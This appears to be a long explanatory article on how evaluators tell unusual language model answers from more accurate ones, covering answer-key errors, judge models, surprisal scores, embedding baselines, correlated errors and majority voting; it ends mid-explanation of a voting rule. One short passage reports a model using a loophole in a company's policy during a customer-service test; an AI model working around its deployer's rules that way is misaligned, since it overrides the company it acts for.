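# Telling unusual language model answers from more accurate ones

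## What it means for an answer to be unusual, and what it means for it to be better

Evaluators mostly test language models by comparing their answers to a set of questions with an answer key and counting the matches. When an answer does not match, the model may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or the two may express the same answer in different ways. A similar doubt arises when one model's answer differs from those of other models. In either case, evaluators have to investigate further to tell an error from an improvement.

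A contest problem shows the difficulty in a case that anyone can check by hand. The last problem in Art of Problem Solving's *2002 USA Team Selection Test* asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n), "in explicit form", for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of mathematical reasoning for language models, includes it among 4,428 competition problems. The Omni-MATH key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). OpenAI's model GPT-5 instead gave a general condition, that m² + n² = 5(mn − 1).

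If m = 9 and n = 2, then mn − 1 is 17, and m² + n² is 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. So (9, 2) is a solution that is missing from the answer key. GPT-5 was right, as Ballon, Algaba and colleagues confirmed in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), a study of how the choice of grader changes scores on Omni-MATH.

The key lists only four pairs because the written solution behind it finds the smallest pairs and presents them as all the pairs. Suppose (m, n) is a solution, and let k be the quotient, so that m² + n² = k(mn − 1). With n and k fixed, this is a quadratic equation in m whose two roots add up to kn. If m is one root, the other is kn − m, which is also a positive whole number. As long as both numbers in the pair are above 1, replacing the larger with the other root gives a smaller pair with the same k, so repeated replacements must end at a pair containing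 a 1. With n = 1, the quotient is (m² + 1)/(m − 1), or m + 1 + 2/(m − 1), which is a whole number only for m = 2 and m = 3, and k is 5 both times. The written solution stops here, but replacing the smaller number instead leads from (1, 2) to (9, 2), then to (9, 43), and so on without end. The contest's wording also hinted that there were more pairs, since a list of four would hardly need the words "in explicit form".

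Two judge models (language models that grade other models' answers) assessed GPT-5's answer. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to treat the key as correct, marked the answer incorrect because it included pairs that the key lacks. Omni-Judge marked the answer correct, but on the mistaken ground that it had the same meaning as the key.

### Unusual compared with what

An answer is unusual only in comparison with something else. GPT-5's answer was unusual compared with the answer key. An answer can also differ from other models' answers, the same model's other answers to the same prompt, or what the grader expected.

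In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answers were wrong, and each was unusual because it differed from the other two models' answers. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if the date was known. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each of these dates was unusual compared with the same model's other answers.

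*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of an answer that differed from what the grader expected. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was working on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a test in which a model acts for customers under a company's rules. It found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. This example is less clear than the pairs because an airline might not agree that using the loophole was better, whereas nobody can dispute that 17 divides 85.

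Whether an answer is unusual depends on what it is compared with. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly. An answer of 1 would have been unusual among these models but would have matched any correct answer key. An evaluator who reports that an answer was unusual therefore has to name the comparison.

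A difference in form alone does not make an answer unusual. On a problem about the height of a cone, the Omni-MATH key gives 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number. Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong, so an evaluator who used its verdicts to count mismatches would have mistakenly recorded the answer as unusual.

### Why one prompt can yield several answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. Each choice affects the probabilities at the next step, so an early difference can make two answers to the same prompt diverge. Raising the temperature setting makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked, and at temperature zero the software always picks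 the most probable token.

Temperature zero often gives different texts for the same prompt, although in principle it should give the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because of the load on the server. The number of requests the server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. When the researchers stopped the order of addition from depending on load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

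The eight answers with "New York City" were rare for the model, and they were not wrong, since Queens is part of the city.

Repeated attempts, or trials, show how typical an answer is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the right answer to a prompt on each trial. Ten trials will then include the right answer at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An evaluator who runs the prompt only once and sees the right answer learns that the model can produce it, but very little about how often it does. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several trials per question. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes.

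### From prompt to score

In the Omni-MATH evaluation, the model was prompted to solve each problem and put its final answer in a box. A grader then received the problem, the model's full answer with its working, and the entry from the answer key. A grader can be a person, a program that compares strings of text, or, as in this case, a judge model. The judge picked out the final answer, compared it with the key, and graded it correct or incorrect. The score is the share of prompts whose answers were graded correct.

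With GPT-5 mini as the grader, GPT-5 scored 84.5% on the 4,181 problems that Ballon and colleagues considered fit for this kind of grading. The pairs problem is one of them, so the wrong grade lowered GPT-5's score by about 0.02 percentage points. That difference is too small to notice, so someone would find the error only by reading the individual answers.

Some evaluators leave such problems out. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which compares methods of getting models to reason, drops Omni-MATH problems whose reference answer describes a family of solutions, because its automatic scoring cannot handle them. This filter is reasonable but limited. It is based on the reference answer, which for the pairs problem is a short finite list, so that problem might well have stayed in.

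Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. If one responds "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If the other guesses and gets 3 of the 30 right, it scores 73 but also gives 27 false answers. Such guesses are one source of unusual answers, and the score doesn't show how many there were.

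### Better means more accurate

For this work, one answer is better than another if it is right and the other is wrong. Ground truth is whether an answer is right, as determined by something other than the models being compared. The answer key is a substitute for ground truth, and a poor one on the pairs problem.

Many questions have no ground truth to check an answer against. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 from people's conversations with models and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Most of the material was recommendations (cities to visit, recipes), emotional matters, and general questions about politics or morals. Whether someone likes a model's unusual choice of city for a holiday has little to do with accuracy.

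Users are not very good at picking the better answer where there is a fact of the matter. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes, when not rejecting both answers, picks one with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, show a similar pattern. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly those votes encourage various traits, and puts structured formatting at 0.17, verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11.

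People seem to care a good deal whether an answer is true, but mostly fail to notice when it is not. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.77 on average and that of incorrect ones at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Once they learned which answers were incorrect, their trust in those fell by 1.42 points. Prior beliefs can also lead people to distrust accurate answers. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the factually correct replies for propaganda.

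Preference and style are worth measuring for their own sake, but an evaluator who uses them to judge accuracy will reward length and tables. Novelty is no better a guide to accuracy, since the three dissertation titles were all original but wrong.

### Four cases, and the mistakes that go with them

An answer can be usual or unusual, and right or wrong. Evaluators make a characteristic mistake in each of these four combinations.

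When an answer is usual and right, the grade is correct, but the evaluator may draw the wrong conclusion from it. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular mathematics tournament in November 2023. The answer key gives 22, GPT-5 answered 22, and Omni-Judge marked it correct. But nobody can work out that number without the tournament's problem statements, so the match is not evidence of mathematical ability. Ballon and colleagues see a risk that the test had leaked into the model's training data. GPT-5 may also have made a lucky guess, since most small numbers will appear somewhere in a contest's problems.

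Wrong answers that are also usual are the easiest to miss, because nothing draws attention to them. An evaluator who took the models' shared answers about DEEPSEEK as confirmation would have settled on two or three Ds. People building an answer key can make the same mistake. Where a competition had no official solutions available, Gao and colleagues took answers that users had posted on a forum, discarded problems with fewer than three answers, and kept those on which the answers agreed, before annotators checked them. Requiring agreement catches one person's slip but not a mistake that most posters make. Once a mistake is in the key, a model that makes it gets credit, so one that had stopped at the same four pairs would have got full marks.

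The pairs problem is a clear example of an answer that is unusual and right, and the evaluator's mistake is to mark it wrong. This mistake penalizes any model that went further than the author of the answer key. A grade of "correct" can also hide a grading error. Omni-Judge reached the right verdict by misreading both answers, and there is no reason to expect that misreading answers will produce the right verdict on the next problem.

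The remaining unusual answers are wrong, like the three birthdays. An evaluator who has recently been misled by a faulty answer key may become too willing to accept unusual answers, especially specific and confident ones. For any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so an answer that differs from the rest has many more ways to be wrong than right. A question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so how much a disagreement reveals depends a lot on the kind of question.

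### The order of work

An evaluator cannot tell from an answer alone which of the four cases it belongs to. The evaluator first measures how unusual the answer is against a stated comparison, then works out what that much disagreement implies about who is right. The next step is to choose a ground truth by which a correct answer counts as correct even if nobody expected it. Only then is it worth setting up a controlled comparison between models, grading their answers without penalising unfamiliar ones, and rechecking the answer key, which contains errors often enough to need it, by a procedure that favours no model. Results from a single prompt are weak evidence about a model in general, so the evaluator combines results over many prompts before ranking the models, and finally decides what can be concluded from the unusual answers.

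## Measure how unusual an answer is

An evaluator can measure how unusual an answer is by counting how often other models give it. This is easy when every answer is a single word. With longer answers, the evaluator first has to remove differences in form.

### Surprisal

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 short prompts to 105 language models, eight times each. Most prompts have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." One asks the model to pick a word. Nearly all the prompts have many acceptable answers.

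Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability among the answers of all the other models:

s = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to that prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models together. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as probable. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to all prompts.

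The added 1 is a correction called smoothing. Without it, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

For example, the models gave 816 answers to the prompt "Pick a word", using 122 distinct words. "Serendipity" came up 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. Suppose one model answered "lantern" in all eight of its runs. The other models then gave 808 answers, of which 16 were "lantern". The probability is (16 + 1)/(808 + 122), or 17/930, and the surprisal is 5.77 bits. Including the model's own answers would give 25/938, or 5.23 bits, and make the choice look more ordinary than it is.

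A program that counts answers must first remove differences in form, because otherwise each variant would look like a rare answer. Parikh's program converts replies to lower case, strips punctuation and keeps only the last word, so "A common color is blue." counts as "blue". It also merges plurals with singulars, and variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Replies of more than 15 words count as failures and get no score.

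### A steady choice or a wide spread

Suppose a second model answered "serendipity" four times and gave a different one-off word in each of the other four runs. Each "serendipity" has a probability of 369/930 and a surprisal of 1.33 bits, while each one-off word has a probability of 1/930 and a surprisal of 9.86 bits. The average surprisal is 5.60 bits, close to the score of the model that always answered "lantern", though the two models behave quite differently.

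Parikh reports three other measures that distinguish such models. Avoidance is the share of a model's answers that differ from the consensus, the answer the models give most often. The novel rate is the share of its answers that no other model gives. Self-distinctness is the number of distinct answers a model gives to a prompt, divided by the number of runs.

| Invented model | Surprisal | Avoidance | Novel rate | Self-distinctness |
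|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lantern" eight times | 5.77 bits | 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| "Serendipity" four times, four one-off words | 5.60 bits | 50% | 50% | 0.63 |

When avoidance is high, low self-distinctness suggests that the model consistently makes the same unusual choice, so the evaluator can expect to see it again on the next run. High self-distinctness suggests random sampling, and another eight runs would probably produce other odd words. Among the real models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, and its self-distinctness over all the prompts was only 0.20. Hermes 4 70B, a community-tuned model, scored 0.71.

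Checking only whether a model avoids the consensus answer can make the model look more original than it is. When models name a condiment other than ketchup, the consensus answer, they name mustard 91% of the time.

A more direct check is greedy decoding, or running a model at temperature zero. Parikh repeated all the prompts this way, and much of the divergence shrank. The unusual answers from WizardLM-2 and DeepSeek v3.2 came mostly from sampling. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of any model in the rerun, and DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 3.23 to 2.03.

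Only 58 of the 105 services applied the temperature setting. The other 47, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, returned answers as varied as before. For those 47, Parikh scores only the model's most frequent answer to each prompt. By this measure Claude Fable 5 gets 1.81 bits and Claude Sonnet 5 gets 1.08, so the gap between them reflects a real difference in their most frequent answers. This version is more practical for most evaluators because it needs only several runs and no control over the temperature.

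### Rare answers can be good or bad

The models largely agreed. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees they named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Overall scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Phi-4 also had the highest score under greedy decoding, at 3.32 bits.

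Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were ones that no other model gave. In a hand-coded sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" (a mineral) and "chrysanthemum". Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Since no other model gave either word, "pectolite" and "barometer" both get the highest surprisal their prompts allow. The sample is small, but it shows that a model's highest-surprisal answers can be a mixture of uncommon knowledge and mistakes.

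Surprisal doesn't measure quality, and this is clearest when a question has one right answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave ten wrong counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, all of them 2 or 3. Scored against those counts, the correct answer of 1 from another model would have a probability of 1/(10 + 3) and a surprisal of 3.70 bits. A wrong answer of 7 would have the same surprisal.

The highest possible score also rises with the number of answers in the comparison pool. In the example, an answer nobody else gave scores 3.70 bits against ten answers and 9.86 bits against 808, so evaluators should avoid comparing surprisals from pools of very different sizes.

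### The score depends on the comparison

An answer that is rare among models may be fairly common among people. Only 3 of 828 model answers named orange as a fruit, but 14% of American undergraduates in an older survey thought of it first. The choice of models seems to matter less, since the ranking hardly changed when Parikh removed each model's relatives from the comparison (a rank correlation of 0.993).

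Small changes in wording can greatly change how unusual an answer is. When asked for a gemstone, the models named diamond 30% of the time and sapphire 27%. When asked for "a precious stone", they named diamond 88% of the time, so "sapphire" went from ordinary to fairly rare. The reasoning setting also affects the score. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default reasoning setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

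Evaluators often ask for answers in JSON, a format that programs can read easily, to remove differences in form, but this request can change the answers themselves. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, reran an earlier version of the census with the replies in JSON, and the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a color in none of 20 ordinary chat runs and in all 20 runs with JSON.

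A model's score can rise when its answers hardly change. Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.56 bits under JSON, although its answers shifted less than those of the typical model. The other models' answers had become more alike, which made Maverick's more unusual by comparison.

Failures to follow the requested format can also look like originality. When asked for CSV format, IBM's Granite model produced it only about 1% of the time, and naively scoring its unformatted replies added 1.49 bits to its score. An evaluator should ask every model for the same format, compare only answers in that format, and count format failures separately.

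### Free text and embedding distance

Few people use language models for one-word answers. Parikh also ran the prompts without the length limit and scored the first definite answer in each reply. The consensus answers mostly stayed the same, with oak at 95%. The ranking of the models changed much more, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two versions. A model's one-word score is therefore only a rough guide to how unusual its longer answers will be.

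The usual way to compare longer texts is with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

Embeddings reflect form as well as content. In a pilot for the census, Parikh measured the distances between models' free-form answers, and Baidu's ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier in content because of its verbosity and formatting. When limited to one-word answers, it scored 1.38 bits, which placed it in the more conventional half of the models, and it gave no unique answers.

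Gibberish has a similar effect. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models in 13 languages. Some of the smallest models appeared to be very diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the output, they found incoherent strings of characters. Anyone who uses embedding distance to find unusual answers needs to read the ones it picks out.

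### A suitable baseline

A similarity score of 0.8 means little until the evaluator knows what score to expect from answers that really are different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

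Some of this contrast is expected, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be closer than random pairs, which mostly answer different prompts and so have no topic in common. The paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original study's data. They looked at pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. To find these pairs, they had a language model label the idea in each response to 15 prompts, and separately used an algorithm to group the embeddings for 50 prompts. The pairs found with the labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them passed the 0.8 threshold. The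 pairs found with the algorithm had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% passed.

So a pair of answers can pass the threshold without sharing an idea. Part of the original effect remains, because same-prompt pairs overall passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But similarity is a weak guide for any particular pair. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than one that doesn't only about 73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

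No single threshold suits every prompt either. Among the labeled ideas, the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.33 on one prompt to 0.81 on another, so a score of 0.8 would be far above typical on the first prompt but about typical on the second.

A suitable baseline uses the same prompt, the same embedding model and answers of similar length, and includes pairs of answers that a reader has judged to express different ideas. An answer is unusual by this measure if it is about as far from the other answers as the two answers in such a pair are from each other.

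Testing whether models are more alike than people requires human answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not have. Davey and colleagues used a public collection with about three human answers to each prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. This supports the view that models are more alike than people, though by much less than the random pairs suggest.

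The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which might have affected the results. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and used a second embedding model, the gap between one model's answers and human answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. They did not report this check for pairs of different models, so the smaller gap of 0.093 between those pairs and pairs of people is less certain.

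### Group answers by meaning, then count

Embedding similarity measures how close two texts are, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether they give the same answer. The evaluator can often do better by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning and then counting the groups as if they were single words.

The rule for grouping answers depends on the task. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts multiple-choice answers as the same if they pick the same option, and answers to math problems as the same if they are mathematically equivalent, whatever the reasoning. Under this rule, the two expressions for the height of the cone in Omni-MATH would fall into one group.

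When answers are sentences, a common way to group them is two-way entailment, which puts two answers together if each implies the other. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with a person's grouping on questions that have several right answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. Where the answers had more than one meaning, entailment judged by a small language model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs. Grouping by embeddings agreed on 66% to 82% of pairs, depending on the method and its settings.

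Two-way entailment puts two answers in separate groups if one is more specific than the other. For example, "Feynman was born in Queens, New York" implies that he was born in New York City, but being born in New York City doesn't imply being born in Queens. An evaluator who only cares about the city needs a looser rule.

Refusals can also look like rare answers if the program splits them into separate groups. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a check of the groups for 100 questions, with ten responses to each. The error rate was about 6%, and most of the errors were long-winded ways of saying "I don't know" that had been split up in this way. The simplest fix is to put all the non-answers into one group before sorting the rest.

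Creative tasks need a looser rule. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names counts as the same story. They trained a classifier on human judgments of this kind, and its labels matched people's on 79% of new pairs. A similar classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reached 78% and did better than prompting GPT-4o or o1-mini. Both classifiers still get about one pair in five wrong, so a person should read any answer that is alone in its group before the evaluator calls it novel.

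A model that gives more varied answers does not necessarily give better ones. Out of ten responses, Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 different answers on average and Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66. But on a ten-point scale that combines novelty with quality, Llama scored 2.81 and Gemma scored 4.63.

Responses that contain several answers can distort the count. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 metaphors about time by what they compared time to, 132 responses listed several metaphors. When every listed metaphor was counted, the variety was equivalent to 6.23 equally common metaphors, compared with only 1.86 among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to count the first answer, all of them or none.

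Once the responses are grouped, the same surprisal formula applies. Those 617 responses used 11 different comparisons, with 525 comparing time to a river and 24 to a weaver. If a model from outside the study compared time to a weaver, the surprisal would be −log₂ (25/628), or 4.65 bits. For a river, it would be 0.26 bits.

Small samples miss some of the possible answers. McCabe and colleagues discuss one way to estimate the total number of groups, which comes from the ecologists' problem of counting species they have not yet seen. It multiplies the number of groups found by n/(n − f), where n is the number of answers and f is the number of groups with only one member. If ten answers fall into five groups and three of those groups have a single member, the estimate is 5 × 10/7, or about seven groups. At least two meanings have probably not appeared yet, so an eleventh answer that matches none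 of the first ten may not be rare.

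## Work out what disagreement says about who is right

A surprisal score measures how rare an answer is among other models, not whether it is right. To estimate how likely it is to be right, an evaluator needs to know how accurate the models usually are, how often they make the same mistakes, and how many wrong answers are possible. The simplest case is three models that split two to one.

### A lone dissenter

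Suppose three models answer a yes/no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model makes a mistake by another no more likely. When one model disagrees with the other two, there are two possibilities. Either the dissenter is right and both others are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)², or the dissenter is wrong and both others are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². The chance that the dissenter is right is therefore:

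p(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = 1 − p

At 80% accuracy, the dissenter is right in 20% of splits. Over 1,000 questions, the three models would split on about 480, and the dissenter would be right on about 96 of those. The formula is simple because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the two opposing votes. That leaves one vote for the majority answer, from a model that is wrong 20% of the time.

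The result changes if the dissenter is the better model. Suppose it is 95% accurate and the other two are 75% accurate. The chance that it is right and both others are wrong is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.059. The chance that it is wrong and both others are right is 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.028. So the dissenter is right in about 68% of such splits.

If the two 75% models always err together, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's answer. The probabilities become 0.95 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.75, so the dissenter has about an 86% chance of being right.

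Agreement among the majority is better evidence that they are right when a question has more answer options. If there are four options and the wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, two models that are both wrong will pick the same one only a third of the time.

| Chance that the dissenter is right | Yes/no, independent errors | Yes/no, other two always err together | Four options, independent errors |
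|---|---|---|---|
| All three models 80% accurate | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Dissenter 95%, other two 75% | 68% | 86% | 41% |

Models seldom choose each wrong option equally often, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If every mistaken model picks the same option, a four-option question behaves like a yes/no question, and the first two columns of the table apply.

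The accuracies in these calculations should come from questions about as hard as the one the models disagree on. Models tend to split on hard questions, where they do worse than their average. If three models are 80% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the kind of question they split on, a model that disagrees with the other two is right 45% of the time.

### Why shared errors weaken a majority

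Errors are correlated when models share them more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as:

e₁e₂ + r√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the models' errors. If the models are wrong 10% and 5% of the time, both would be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 2.2% if r were 0.26. The maximum is 5%, when the better model errs only on questions the other also gets wrong.

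Choosing models from different developers is of limited help in avoiding shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method, pairs from different model families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

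For larger groups, a formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026).

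All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these items are ambiguous enough that the annotators' majority label is not the only defensible one. But the models also shared errors on a test of preference judgments with fixed correct answers, where the nine together were worth 2.0 independent votes.

A majority vote loses most of its advantage over a single model well before the models always agree. If three independent models are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 89.6% when each model is 80% accurate. In the statistical model of shared errors used in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, the majority's accuracy falls to 81.6% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 80% when the three always agree. The trading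 signals had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the signals were independent.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models were all wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while an estimate from the pairwise correlations gave 2.3%. How often every model fails also depends on the form of the question. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, no model got 10 of them right. One likely reason is that some model in a large group will guess the right option, so when only one model gets a multiple-choice question right, that is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

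Models can agree because they share habits, not only because they share knowledge. As a control, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one, so no answer could be right. Agreement between some pairs of models still reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance. The researchers attribute this to similar training and design, although the experiment cannot separate the two.

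### How often the majority was wrong

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often a lone dissenter was right. They put 1,754 questions from six tests to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%. The rate varied a lot by test:

| Test | Splits | Minority right |
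|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 14.0% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 236 | 20.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76 | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 27.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 42.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 115 | 47.0% |

The models cast these votes after two rounds of debate, in which each model saw the others' answers and could change its own. By then, some dissenters had probably switched to the majority answer and others had kept their own, so the 25.5% is a poor estimate for models that answer separately. The range also shows that no single figure would suit every kind of question.

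Siding with the minority in every split would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. He and colleagues did better by training a small classifier on records of the debates, including how much support each side's arguments received. It overturned 48 majority votes and was right on 39 of them, but the minority had been correct 175 times. The classifier also needed questions with known answers to learn from.

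Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether better ways of counting votes would help. They took 25 samples from each of five open models on yes/no and true/false questions from four tests. They compared five voting rules:

- choose the most common answer;
- choose the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects the answer to be;
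- apply the "surprisingly popular" rule, explained below.

None of the rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a test of factual questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left another's unchanged at 69.9%. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, every rule scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples favors the model's most common answer to each question, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a yes/no question on 60% of its samples, the majority of 25 samples is right about 85% of the time. If it gives the right answer on 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. Gains on the first kind of question can cancel losses on the second.

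Different models also gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the MATH questions that more than one of them got wrong. These questions are not multiple choice, so models that erred independently would rarely have given the same wrong answer.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests whether a model's most common answer is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree more. For the study, 53 participants in a graduate course put each question 50 times to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collecting 265,000 samples. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with more accuracy.

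Agreement was a positive signal in every comparison, but the signal was weakest where agreement was highest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all the orders on only 56% of questions, so an evaluator should shuffle the options before taking repeated answers as a sign of confidence.

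A smaller comparison suggests that agreement between models from different companies can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their individual answering tendencies would predict. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions. The main study left out models trained to reason at length, so its correlations may not apply to them.

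### The surprisingly popular rule

If the majority is often wrong, an evaluator needs some way to recognize when. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed to "select the answer that is more popular than people predict". The rule works as follows:

1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what share of the group will give each answer.
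3. Average those predictions.
4. Choose the answer whose actual share is higher than its predicted share.

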